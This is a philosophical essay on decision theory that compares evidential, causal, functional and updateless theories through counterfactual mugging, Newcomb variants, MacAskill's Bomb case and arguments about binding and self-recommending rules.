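Without further information, everyone should bet on the Yankees. But just before Mary places each bet, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win it.

Mary is an evidentialist. If she hears that she will win, a bet on the Yankees would bring her $1 and a bet on the Red Sox $2. If she hears that she will lose, the Yankees would cost her $2 and the Red Sox only $1. Either way she bets on the Red Sox, and she loses an average of 70 cents a game. Over Meacham's series of ten games, she expects to lose $7, whereas she would expect to gain $7 if she wore earplugs. Before the first game, she would pay up to $14 for the earplugs.

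The predictor's announcement has no effect on the game, so a causalist bets on the Yankees whatever the predictor announces, and expects to gain $7. Arntzenius has to assume that the causalist has no opinion about which bet it will place. If it were sure that it would bet on the Yankees, it would conclude from "you will lose" that the Red Sox were going to win, and it would want to bet on them instead.

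Defenders of EDT have objected to the example. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, argue that the example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averages Mary's winnings over the wrong population of acts. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, reports a related reply from Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Ahmed thinks we should judge what is foreseeable by the evidence the agent has when she chooses. If Mary already knows that she will win, she can foresee that betting on the Red Sox will win her $2 and betting on the Yankees only $1. Schwarz answers that judging a choice by its expected payoff on that evidence, calculated with conditional probabilities, already assumes EDT.

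Ahmed's reply does not reduce Mary's losses from hearing the announcements. Before the first game, she can foresee on her own evidence that listening will leave her $14 worse off on average. The next section discusses whether these losses show that she is irrational.

### Keeping a secret

In the card game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice loses *p*² dollars, where *p* is Bob's stated probability that her card is high. Bob loses *p*² dollars if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² if it is high, so he does best by stating what he believes. He sits in the next room and can't see Alice's face, so he has to rely on knowing how she thinks. Alice loses an average of 25 cents if she always hides her card and 50 cents if she reveals low ones.

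After seeing a low card, Alice reveals it whether she is an evidentialist or a causalist, because revealing it reduces her loss to zero. If she has to leave instructions before seeing the card, the two choose differently. An evidentialist expects to lose 25 cents on average by always hiding the card and 50 cents by revealing low cards, so she asks for it to stay hidden. A causalist treats Bob's opinion of her as settled. If Bob would say *h* about a hidden card, always hiding costs *h*² and revealing low cards costs half of that, so a causalist reveals low cards and loses 50 cents on average. An evidentialist would therefore pay up to 25 cents not to see her card, while a causalist would pay nothing.

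Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game of concealment with much larger stakes. Chooser sees how a fair coin landed and says "Up" or "Down". Demon hears this and guesses how the coin landed, and gets a point if the guess is right. Demon can't see the coin but has predicted what Chooser would say after each result. Chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

| Coin and choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
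|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, Chooser should say Up. If it lands tails, the better choice depends on what Demon has predicted. If Demon expects Up after both results, Demon learns nothing about the coin from Up and is surprised by Down, so it guesses at random in either case. Up is then worth 34 on average and Down 22. If Demon expects Down after tails, saying Down leads Demon to guess correctly and is worth 44, while saying Up makes Demon think the coin landed heads and is worth 40.

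An evidentialist takes each choice as a sign that Demon predicted it, so it compares 34 with 44 and says Down. It gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. A Chooser who always said Up would average 127, mainly because Demon would wrongly guess tails half the time when the coin landed heads, and Chooser would get 400 each time. An evidentialist that hadn't seen the coin would have said Up, so seeing the coin lowers its average by 85 units.

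Only some causalists do better here. Weatherson stresses that CDT is now a family of theories that all recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem but differ on cases like this one, where the better act depends on the prediction. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow's version adds up each act's payoffs under the two predictions. Up gets 34 + 40 = 74 and Down gets 22 + 44 = 66, so his causalist chooses Up and averages 127. Arntzenius's own causal theory gives the same answer as EDT in this choice, so a causalist who follows it also averages 42.

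### How well the other party has to know the agent

Omega, the predictor in Newcomb's problem and Mary's announcer all sound superhuman, but most of these losses don't require anyone superhuman. Looking starts to cost an evidentialist money at quite different levels of accuracy:

| Case | What the other party has to predict | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Omega's coin | Whether the agent would pay on tails | 50.5% |
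| Transparent boxes | Whether the agent takes one box or both | 50.05% |
| Alice's card | Whether Alice reveals low cards | about 76% |
| Baseball bets | Which bet Mary will place and who will win | about 94.6% |

If the boxes are transparent and the predictor is right with probability *a*, an agent that always takes only B expects *a* × $1,000,000, and one that always takes both expects (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. These amounts are equal when *a* is 50.05 per cent. This threshold is low for the same reason as Omega's.

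For the card game, "accuracy" means the probability that Bob gives to Alice's actual habit. If he thinks there is a chance *s* that she reveals low cards, he gives a hidden card a probability of 1/(2 − *s*) of being high. Suppose he is 90 per cent sure of her habit, and right. If she always hides her card, he says about 0.53 and she loses 28 cents. If she reveals low cards, she loses 41 cents on average. When he is only 76 per cent sure, the two habits cost her about the same. An old friend or a regular card partner could easily be that accurate.

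Of the four cases in the table, only Mary's needs a nearly perfect predictor before the agent loses by learning more. If the announcements are right 90 per cent of the time, whichever team she bets on and whichever team wins, a Red Sox bet announced as a winner would still win only half the time, because the Yankees are such strong favourites. That bet is worth 50 cents, against about 96 cents for a Yankees bet with the same announcement, so Mary would stay with the Yankees and lose nothing by listening. She starts to bet on the Red Sox only when the announcements are right about 94.6 per cent of the time. Knowing Mary's habits isn't enough to reach that level, because the announcer also has to know who will win the games.

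### Does EDT mismanage the news?

An evidentialist that pays not to find out how a coin landed can seem to be hiding from bad news. David Lewis made a similar charge in 1981, when he accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein think he was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show it, since other theories recommend taking one box for different reasons. They offer a new case, Torture, which doesn't need a predictor.

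John's captors have secretly tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, they will eventually release him unharmed, and if it landed tails, they will torture him. While he waits, a light flashes twice. Each flash is either red or green, with a 90 per cent chance of red on tails and a 10 per cent chance on heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash will be red. His captors then erase his memory of the round, so he never knows whether he is seeing the first flash or the second. He is certain he will choose the same way every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

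Paying can't help John, because the coin has already landed and a rigged light won't change what his captors do. But if he is someone who pays, he may have rigged the red light himself, and a rigged light would be no evidence about the coin. Seeing red is therefore weaker evidence that he will be tortured if he pays than if he doesn't. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate the probabilities for a version in which one flash is bright and the other dim, with a second coin deciding the order. If John sees a dim red light, his probability of torture is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does. An evidentialist who cares enough about avoiding torture will pay to lower that probability.

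Comparing 2,000 hypothetical prisoners who never pay with 2,000 who always do shows where the improvement comes from. The captors torture 1,000 in each group.

| | See a dim red light | Of these, tortured | Share tortured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Always pay | 1,090 | 945 | 86.7% |

Rigging the device makes 90 more prisoners see a dim red light, 45 of whom will be tortured. This lowers the share of prisoners seeing the light who will be tortured, but it saves nobody. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that forecasts your migraines to send false alarms too, so that each alarm is less upsetting. EDT would not recommend buying the false alarms, because they wouldn't change your risk of a migraine, but learning that you had bought them in the past would be good news, and John is in effect paying now for evidence that he paid earlier.

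John also loses by looking. Before the first flash, an evidentialist in his position can work out that it will spend an average of $1.09 rigging the lights without becoming any safer, so it would pay a dollar for a blindfold. A causalist never pays to rig the lights, so it has no use for a blindfold.

Isaacs and Levinstein consider several ways for an evidentialist to avoid the conclusion that John should pay. On one view of how people should reason when they don't know what time it is, John learns from seeing red only that he sees red at least once. He would then be equally likely to face torture whether he paid or not, so under EDT he should keep his dollar. The bright and dim lights block this move by making each of his experiences unique. For philosophers who think an agent that loses its memory is already irrational, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest replacing the two rounds with twins who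 are sure to choose alike. A more promising way to avoid the conclusion is to add a rule to EDT that forbids any act that would look worse than an alternative once the agent had decided on it. They concede that this would probably stop John from paying, but object that such rules sometimes forbid every available act.

Ahmed disputes what should count as behaving like an ostrich. He favours a definition on which an ostrich-like theory would recommend tampering directly with one's own beliefs, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful, and EDT doesn't recommend that. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that it doesn't, but they think paying is a mistake whatever we call it.

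An evidentialist could also answer as Ahmed does about the baseball bets, and judge John's choice only by the evidence he has when he makes it. Among prisoners who see a dim red light, those who pay do escape torture more often. But the table shows that this is only because paying changes who sees a dim red light, and that paying doesn't change how many prisoners are tortured. If comparing only the prisoners who see that light is right, the comparison supports paying even though it benefits nobody.

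The fee an evidentialist would pay to avoid learning how Omega's coin landed is easier to defend. Isaacs and Levinstein think Optional Newcomb is less troublesome for EDT than Torture, because the agent who pays $1 to keep the box closed is preventing its later self from making a choice it now thinks is bad. John's dollar doesn't affect any later choice that matters. An evidentialist that pays to stay ignorant of the coin is likewise preventing its later self from refusing to pay Omega. If it does so before Omega predicts, its ignorance causes the prize, and even a causalist would pay for ignorance then if it expected to become an evidentialist overnight. If it does so after Omega predicts, its ignorance is only evidence that Omega predicted payment, and to a causalist the fee will look much like John's dollar.

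## Why might refusing to pay be right?

Suppose the agent had no chance to bind itself or to avoid learning how the coin landed. It has seen tails, Omega is asking for $100, and CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. Before the toss, the expected payoff for refusers is $4,950 lower than for payers. People who defend refusing can accept this and still deny that refusing is a mistake. Most of their arguments come from debates about other cases, but they apply here with little change.

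### A certain loss

The simplest reason to refuse is that paying costs the agent $100 and gains it nothing. The agent knows that the coin landed tails. It will never meet Omega again, and there is no other branch where a copy of it collects the prize. The calculation made before the toss includes $5,000 for heads, but nobody will receive that money. An agent that still counts it seems to be ignoring what it knows about how the coin landed.

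In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill turns this thought into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what utility each act would bring, it should choose the act that brings the most. Such an agent has no uncertain outcomes to average, so it doesn't need expected utility theory. Once the agent knows the coin landed tails, paying would leave it $100 poorer than refusing, so it should refuse.

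MacAskill used the principle against functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed as a rival to CDT and EDT. An agent that follows FDT considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave one answer rather than another, including wherever somebody else has run or modelled that procedure. Its defenders think it recommends paying Omega. FDT has a following on Less Wrong but hardly any in universities. Only a handful of academic decision theorists accept it, according to a June 2026 blog post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*.

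MacAskill uses a case called Bomb to show what violating Guaranteed Payoffs can involve. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, which will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you to predict which box you would take, and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted you would take Right. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left you a note explaining that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

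CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100 and living. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left, because if your procedure had that output, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not planted the bomb. Ex ante, if the predictor is equally reliable about everyone, always taking Left saves $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion, so it is the better policy unless burning to death is worse for you than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

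Bomb has the same structure as counterfactual mugging. The agent can see that things have turned out badly, and the policy that was best beforehand now requires an act that is plainly worse. Bomb makes the certain loss much harder to dismiss. But part of the horror comes from the size of the loss, and someone who would never take Left might still pay $100.

MacAskill expects the objection that no one should be completely certain of any fact about the world. He replies that people are certain of whatever belongs to their evidence, and that a principle about near-certainty would work just as well for his argument. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a post from August 2025, goes further and denies that the agent knows the coin landed tails, because Omega may predict by running a simulation, and the agent may be that simulation. A commenter on the post, discussing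 Bomb, objects that this argument fails if the predictor analyses your brain without simulating you.

Someone who defends paying can instead accept that the agent knows how the coin landed, but deny that this settles what it should do. Abram Demski, who commented on both MacAskill's draft and the published post, thinks a decision problem should always specify how agents get into it. He calls this the problem's construction, and he would judge agents by how well they deal with the whole of it. Omega's construction includes a toss that could have landed heads, so what happens on heads is part of the problem.

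MacAskill thinks that judging choices by earlier probabilities leads to silly advice. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you tasted both and preferred hummus. By your earlier probabilities, he argues, you should still choose avocado. Demski answers that we should compare policies. Choosing whichever sandwich you turn out to like is a better policy than always choosing avocado, even by the probabilities you had before tasting either. As with the bet on Red Rum, planning ahead and updating lead to the same choice. Demski's answer also shows that a payer doesn't have to ignore the evidence, because it observes tails and then does what its policy prescribes for tails.

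Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, uses a case of blackmail to question why an agent that has seen tails should care how its policy would have done on heads. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Under FDT, you should not pay, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they can foresee that those people won't pay. Defying the blackmailer corresponds to paying Omega. Schwarz finds this advice insane, because you are already being blackmailed and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He thinks that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what one should do in it. Likewise, an agent that has seen tails can no longer get the $10,000.

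Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Meacham makes a related point about the objection that an agent should choose by its current probabilities. If the objectors mean that only maximising expected utility by those probabilities is reasonable, they are assuming what they need to show. A payer who judges every choice by the ex ante calculation makes the opposite assumption. Everyday decisions can't settle the dispute, because both methods lead to the same choice in nearly all of them. Guaranteed Payoffs may seem obvious only because following it in ordinary life never leaves us worse off.

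### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Imagine that Omega visits 100 payers and 100 refusers, and that the coin lands heads for half of each group.

| | The 50 who get heads | The 50 who get tails | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | +$500,000 | −$5,000 | +$495,000 |
| Refusers | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Payers can ask refusers, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" Evidentialists have long asked causalists the same question about Newcomb's problem, where people who take one box usually end up much richer than people who take both.

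David Lewis (1981) defended the causalists in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* The millions weren't available to them when they chose, he argued, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational." He was following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who held that if a good predictor of behaviour gives large rewards to people it expects to act irrationally, then irrational people will get rich. Their wealth results from the predictor's policy and doesn't show that they chose rationally. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the irrational act doesn't cause the reward.

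Refusers can say the same about Omega. The 50 who got tails never had a chance to choose $10,000, while the 50 who got heads made no choice and missed the prize because Omega predicted that they would sensibly refuse to pay on tails.

The table also supports refusing because all the payers' gains are in the heads column, where nobody decides anything. In the tails column, where people choose whether to pay, each refuser ends up $100 better off than each payer. Schwarz makes this kind of comparison when he asks what it means for one decision theory to do better than another. He grants that agents who follow FDT may do better on average across a population, partly because they face different situations. He prefers to judge a theory by its results in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, but he says he can't prove that this test is better.

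Lewis, too, wanted to know whether his answer should convince the other side, and he concluded with regret that it shouldn't. He imagined a predictor who instead promises a million to anyone who makes the choice that EDT calls irrational. With a million in one box and a thousand in the other, EDT favours taking one box whenever doing so raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001. If EDT called taking one box irrational, the predictor would leave the million for people who take one box. Taking one box would then make the million almost certain, so EDT would favour it. The same problem arises if EDT calls taking both boxes irrational, because the million would then go to people who take both. The predictor therefore can't keep the promise. Evidentialists consider a choice rational if they know it has already been richly rewarded. They can therefore consistently go on thinking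 that the millions prove something, even though causalists can consistently deny it.

In counterfactual mugging, evidentialists are on the same side of this argument as causalists. An evidentialist who has seen tails thinks paying is irrational, yet before the toss they can foresee that Omega will make payers richer. Lewis's contradiction doesn't arise, because Omega gives the reward on heads and the supposedly irrational act happens on tails. Evidentialists who refuse therefore need Gibbard and Harper's answer as much as causalists do. Gibbard and Harper introduced the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes to show that evidentialists can end up poor too.

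Meacham finds their answer unsatisfying because any theory will judge the acts it recommends to be rational and the others irrational, so calling the rich irrational shows only that the theory is consistent. He thinks that cases in which both CDT and EDT lose may mean either that we should stop judging decision theories by how rich their followers get or that we should be unhappy with both theories.

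### Wanting to be a payer, and refusing

A refuser can agree that it is good to be a payer and still think paying is irrational. Parfit (2001) defends this combination against David Gauthier in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. Gauthier thought self-interested people should try to have the dispositions that can be expected to make their lives go best, and that an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. He wanted to show that it is rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would be better for us, because people who can see what we are like will make agreements with us only if we are trustworthy.

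In Parfit's main counterexample to Gauthier's view, a robber threatens to start killing Parfit's children unless Parfit opens his safe. Parfit takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it and knows what it does, so he realises that threats have become useless. Before the robber leaves, Parfit beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. It was rational to take the drug, and being insane is the best state for him to be in. But the beating and the burning do no good, since the robber already knows that he is insane. Gauthier's view implies that these acts are rational, and Parfit finds that hard to believe.

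In another example, Parfit is on a desert island with someone who tries to enslave him with threats. Each can tell what the other is disposed to do, so Parfit protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. Then the other person has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that Parfit should ignore the threat and die, because he had acquired the disposition for good reasons. Gauthier later held that an agent should act on a disposition only if they still have reason to believe that acquiring it made their life go better, so they don't have to stick to one they know has failed.

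Gauthier's change of mind affects what his view implies about Omega. Suppose an agent made itself a payer before Omega's prediction. It had an excellent reason to do so, since being a payer was worth $4,950 in expectation. But if the coin lands tails, the agent knows that being a payer has brought it no money and is about to cost it $100. Paying is still rational on Gauthier's original view, but not on his revised one.

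Even if paying is irrational, it might be rational to believe that it is rational. The belief could be profitable, because agents who hold it are more likely to be payers. Gauthier argued in a similar way that, by the standards of the ordinary theory of self-interest, we should give up that theory and believe his instead. Parfit reports an objection from Shelly Kagan: the two theories conflict, so if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the ordinary theory is false, its implications about what to believe don't matter. A refuser can say that the $4,950 is a practical reason to believe that paying is rational, but not evidence that it is.

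MacAskill reaches a similar position by suggesting that we apply CDT separately to acts, characters, dispositions and methods of deciding. If the agent already has a disposition to pay when Omega predicts, that disposition causes Omega to hand over $10,000 on heads, so it is the better disposition to have. The act of paying on tails is wrong because it causes only a loss of $100. MacAskill thinks paying is an irrational act that results from the best disposition, not an act that is both rational and irrational.

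This separation is easier to accept about the robber than about Omega. Parfit's drug disrupts everything he does, and the damage is a side effect of something useful, but being a payer just means paying when the coin lands tails. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* similarly argues that in Newcomb's problem, being someone who takes one box is no different from actually taking one box. If Omega is never wrong, an agent that refuses on tails was never a payer, so an agent can't have the disposition that MacAskill recommends and also act as he recommends. Parfit accepts a similar consequence, that if the best dispositions lead to some irrational acts, nobody can always act rationally, because failing to acquire those dispositions would also be irrational.

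Schwarz points out that we could also make agents resist blackmail by changing what they care about. An agent who follows CDT and would rather be ruined than submit will not submit. In the same way, a causalist that would feel more than $100 worth of shame at refusing Omega would pay, and Omega would reward it if the coin landed heads. This may partly explain why paying is appealing, since most people care about integrity and keeping their side of a bargain. But it doesn't help the agent in Nesov's story if that agent only wants money.

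That agent's theory of rational choice recommends adopting a different theory. Meacham discusses this problem using a term from Skyrms, calling a decision rule *self-recommending* if, by its own standards, it is among the best rules to adopt. He doesn't expect any rule to recommend itself to every agent. For example, an agent that knows it will forget how a coin landed may do better by committing to a bet now than by using any sensible rule later, and an agent whose values are about to change may not want its later self to pursue the new ones. Meacham therefore considers only agents that update correctly, keep the same values and don't expect to break their own rule.

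The agent that Omega visits meets all these conditions. If the agent used either CDT or EDT to evaluate decision rules before Omega predicts, a rule that pays on tails would have an expected value of $4,950, while CDT and EDT would each have an expected value of $0. Meacham regards this kind of failure as a prima facie reason to look for another rule.

### The missing ability to bind

Perhaps refusers do badly only because they can't bind themselves in advance, and not because their decision rule is at fault. An agent that could bind itself to pay before Omega's prediction would get the expected $4,950 without giving up CDT or EDT.

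Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argue this way about several puzzles in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. In one, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. In Meacham's version, the whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to Eve, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden and loses 10 units. Suppose she is sure that taking one piece won't affect what she does about the others. Then she is always better off taking it. If she takes only finitely many others, she gets more apple without being expelled, and if she takes infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway. So she takes every piece and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had taken none.

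If Eve could bind herself to stop after a million pieces, she would. A mere plan to stop wouldn't help, because the next piece would still be worth taking when she got there. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is perfectly rational and that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind." They reject the idea that her sequence of choices could be irrational even though each choice is rational. People make one decision at a time, so a rule about whole sequences couldn't motivate them.

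Under what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves. Binding here has to mean having an extra option that fixes the later act. Strong willpower wouldn't be enough, because a strong-willed agent that sticks to evidential decision theory will still refuse to pay if the coin lands tails.

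This principle helps evidentialists more than it helps causalists. Once Omega has made its prediction, a causalist has no reason to bind itself, so it would suffer the loss even if it could do so, and the principle doesn't excuse such a loss.

Meacham rejects the principle altogether. He thinks a case in which the agent can bind itself is a different case, and that doing well there doesn't excuse a theory for doing badly in the original one. He compares the appeal to binding with an excuse that causalists have used in a problem called Death in Damascus. A man must go to either Damascus or Aleppo. Death has predicted which city he will choose and will be waiting there. Whichever city the man settles on, CDT implies that the other would be safer, so his decision is unstable. Some causalists have answered that the instability goes away if he can choose by tossing a coin. But if Death can't predict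 the coin, the toss raises the man's chance of surviving from almost zero to 50 per cent. That he is much better off with a coin doesn't show what he should do without one. Meacham adds that being omniscient is also desirable, yet we don't excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who aren't.

Meacham thinks the Binding Principle looks plausible because people confuse it with a claim based on "ought implies can", that a bad result doesn't count against any particular decision rule if *no* rule could avoid it without binding. He accepts this claim, but it doesn't excuse CDT or EDT, because other rules do avoid the bad results. He states one himself, which is to do whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to do. An agent that follows this rule pays Omega on tails and has an expected gain of $4,950 before the toss, without having bound itself to anything.

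Schwarz is more sympathetic to Arntzenius and colleagues. He is inclined to think that an ideally rational agent would be able to bind itself, just as he thinks it would be able to choose at random. Such an agent might take one box in Newcomb's problem because it had bound itself to do so, but he denies that anyone could rationally *decide* to take one box when the time came. On this view, an agent could rationally bind itself in advance to pay Omega, but could not rationally choose to pay after seeing tails.

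Some agents can't bind themselves, and Meacham seems right that a theory of choice should tell them what to do. His "ought implies can" argument shows that a rule can avoid the ex ante loss, but it doesn't show that these agents should pay. A refuser will point out that the rule avoids that loss by recommending a sure loss on tails. Meacham concedes that rules like his also have counterintuitive results, and that some form of standard decision theory may still be the best overall.

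### Two selves with different evidence

The person who hears about the deal on Monday wants to pay at that point, but wants to refuse on Tuesday, after the coin has landed tails. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* denies that rationality requires the unity as an agent over time that this person seems to lack. Hedden holds that what you ought to believe at a given time doesn't directly depend on what you believe at other times, and that you should treat your beliefs about your own past or future attitudes the same way as your beliefs about anyone else's.

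Hedden begins with an apparent counterexample. Frank, a physicist, keeps switching between interpretations of quantum mechanics during a single day, although he learns nothing new. At a conference, different physicists hold these different interpretations. Frank seems irrational and the conference doesn't, which suggests that people have to agree with their earlier selves in a way that they don't have to agree with each other. Hedden explains the difference by the evidence. The physicists at the conference have different evidence, while Frank's evidence stays the same all day, so his beliefs should too.

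By this standard, the person who changes their mind about Omega is in the same position as the conference. By Tuesday they have seen the coin, which they hadn't on Monday. If two friends with the same goals disagreed about paying because only one had seen the coin, we wouldn't think either was irrational.

Hedden supports his view with puzzles about personal identity. In one, a teletransporter destroys a woman's body and creates two exact duplicates in different cities. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. But if one duplicate receives new evidence, we can say what she ought to believe without resolving that disagreement. Hedden concludes that requirements of rationality shouldn't mention personal identity over time. He also argues that being rational means thinking sensibly from one's own perspective, and that this perspective consists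 of one's present mental state.

He even rejects the rule of updating, which ties new beliefs to old ones, and would replace it with a rule about what to believe given one's present evidence. This doesn't affect the case for refusing, because on Tuesday the evidence includes the fact that the coin landed tails. The agent should therefore be sure that it landed tails, regardless of what the agent believed on Monday.

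The paper is about belief, but in his doctoral thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), Hedden also criticises arguments that infer irrationality from losses over time. The best known describe a "money pump", a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that together are certain to leave it worse off. The complaint against refusers has a similar form but a weaker basis, because a refuser keeps the money it started with however the coin lands. It loses only by comparison with what a payer would have expected.

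Other philosophers think rationality does impose some requirements over time. Abelard Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that there are norms for mental processes, such as reasoning, and that Hedden's arguments do not refute them. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends a norm that people should fill in the details of plans they have only sketched. Neither proposal does much to justify paying in Nesov's story, because the agent learns of the deal and the coin's result at the same moment. It has no earlier plan to fill in and no deliberation about Omega to complete.

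A better answer for a payer is to accept Hedden's view and pay anyway. Meacham shows that a rule can recommend the policy that was best beforehand and still depend only on the agent's present beliefs, values and available acts. An agent that follows such a rule doesn't have to obey its earlier self or keep any promise. If Hedden is right, refusers don't have to justify disagreeing with their earlier selves, but it doesn't follow that they should refuse.

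### What a refuser can grant

A refuser can agree that it would have been wise to bind oneself beforehand. Schwarz thinks that no one can rationally decide to take one box, but calls it uncontroversial that people who learn of Newcomb's problem before the prediction should commit themselves to taking one box if they can. The same is true of Omega's deal. A refuser that had signed the contract with the $1,000 penalty on Monday would pay on tails, and would have no more reason to regret signing than someone who loses a favourable bet has to regret making it.

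But a reason to bind oneself on Monday need not be a reason to pay on Tuesday if one didn't bind oneself. Binding would have given one an even chance of $10,000, but once the coin has landed tails, paying the $100 gains one nothing.

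## Why might paying be right after the coin has landed?

An agent that pays Omega $100 on tails knows it will get nothing back. People who would pay anyway have quite different reasons, and an agent that rejects one may still accept another. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), a Less Wrong post, sorts these reasons by what could persuade someone who wouldn't already pay. UDT is updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that was best by the probabilities it held before observing anything, so anyone who already accepts UDT would pay.

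### A rule that recommends itself

A payer can appeal to the test of self-recommendation, which CDT and EDT both fail if the agent applies it before Omega predicts. In 1982, Skyrms started from the idea that choosing a decision method for a whole series of problems is itself a decision problem. To make the test exact, Meacham defines a *comprehensive strategy* as an assignment of an act to every decision problem, and a *perspective* as a set of probabilities and utilities that an agent might have. A rule passes the test from a given perspective if the strategies its followers carry out are among those the rule ranks highest from that perspective.

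Meacham's own example of EDT failing is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Evidentialists who can see the boxes always take both, a strategy worth about $1,000. Yet before they see the boxes, EDT ranks that strategy far below a rival's strategy of always taking only box B, which is worth about $1,000,000.

One of Meacham's restrictions on the test excludes agents who expect to break their own rule, such as an alcoholic who enjoys the local bar but expects to drink if she goes. EDT ranks going and staying sober above staying at home, but it advises her to stay at home because she expects to drink, so the mismatch does not count against EDT. An evidentialist waiting for the transparent boxes does not expect to break its rule, and does badly because it is sure to follow it.

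Demski, in *Understanding Trust* (2025), considers a decision theory in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. For Omega's deal, whether a theory does this depends on when the agent asks:

| When the agent asks which rule to have | EDT recommends | CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Before Omega predicts | A rule that pays | A rule that pays |
| After the prediction, before seeing the coin | A rule that pays | CDT |
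| After seeing tails | EDT | CDT |

The agent in Nesov's story first hears of the deal when it sees tails, so it starts in the bottom row, where each theory recommends itself. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes the same limit using "Son of X", the rule an agent ends up with if it starts with some theory X and, at the first opportunity, commits itself to whatever X then recommends. An agent that adopts such a rule before meeting Omega will pay, but if it meets Omega first, the rule gives it no reason to pay.

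As with binding, the timing of the prediction matters. If Omega made its prediction on Sunday, before the agent adopted its new rule, Son of CDT refuses to pay on Tuesday, but Son of EDT can still pay.

An evidentialist might want to run the test differently and ask which rule does best by the agent's probabilities at the moment of each choice. EDT always passes that version, but only because that version uses EDT's own standard, and any other rule would also pass a test that used its own standard. Meacham's version evaluates all the choices from one fixed perspective, so a rule can fail it.

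People who have only read about Omega are still in the top row of the table. If they think someone may predict their choices in the future, they have a good reason to become payers now, even by CDT's standards. That reason comes too late for the agent in the story, unless the test shows something about which theory is correct, not just which would have been useful to have. In *Can you control the past?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith warns against inferring too quickly that a theory is correct because it is useful to have. If Omega paid millions to people who believe that Paris is in Ohio, acquiring the belief might be worthwhile, but it would still be false.

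A payer can reply that the comparison with Paris is unfair. The location of Paris makes the belief false however much it earns, but it is hard to say what could make a decision rule mistaken other than how well its followers can expect to do. Omega also rewards any agent that would pay, regardless of how it reasons or what it believes. Carlsmith allows that an argument from useful changes to oneself might work if restricted to "fair" cases, and Omega's deal is arguably one. The refuser will still say that a rule should be judged by what its followers can get from their current position, and the fact that a rule recommends itself doesn't settle whether that is right.

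### Caring about what did not happen

An agent could also pay because it cares about the world in which the coin landed heads. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT on Less Wrong in 2009, lets an agent have preferences about what happens in every possible world, not only its own. On a common reading, the agent's probabilities before the toss measure how much it cares about each world. When such an agent sees tails, it learns which world it is acting in, but it still cares about the heads world as much as before. Paying is therefore still worth $4,950 to it after the toss, and its ex ante and ex post judgements always agree.

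Paying can be right even if the agent cares much less about the world that didn't happen than about the actual one. Suppose the agent values a dollar in the world that didn't happen at a fraction *w* of a dollar in the actual one. On tails, paying is then worth *w* × $10,000 − $100, so the agent should pay if *w* is above 1 per cent. If the prize were only $101, *w* would have to be above 99 per cent.

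Caring about the heads world doesn't give a causalist a reason to pay, because handing over $100 in one world causes nothing in another. An evidentialist can treat paying as evidence of what Omega predicts in the heads world, and therefore of how much it pays out there. So this reason for paying requires both unusual values and a theory other than CDT. But it can motivate an agent that had no chance to prepare, which a commitment made on Monday can't do.

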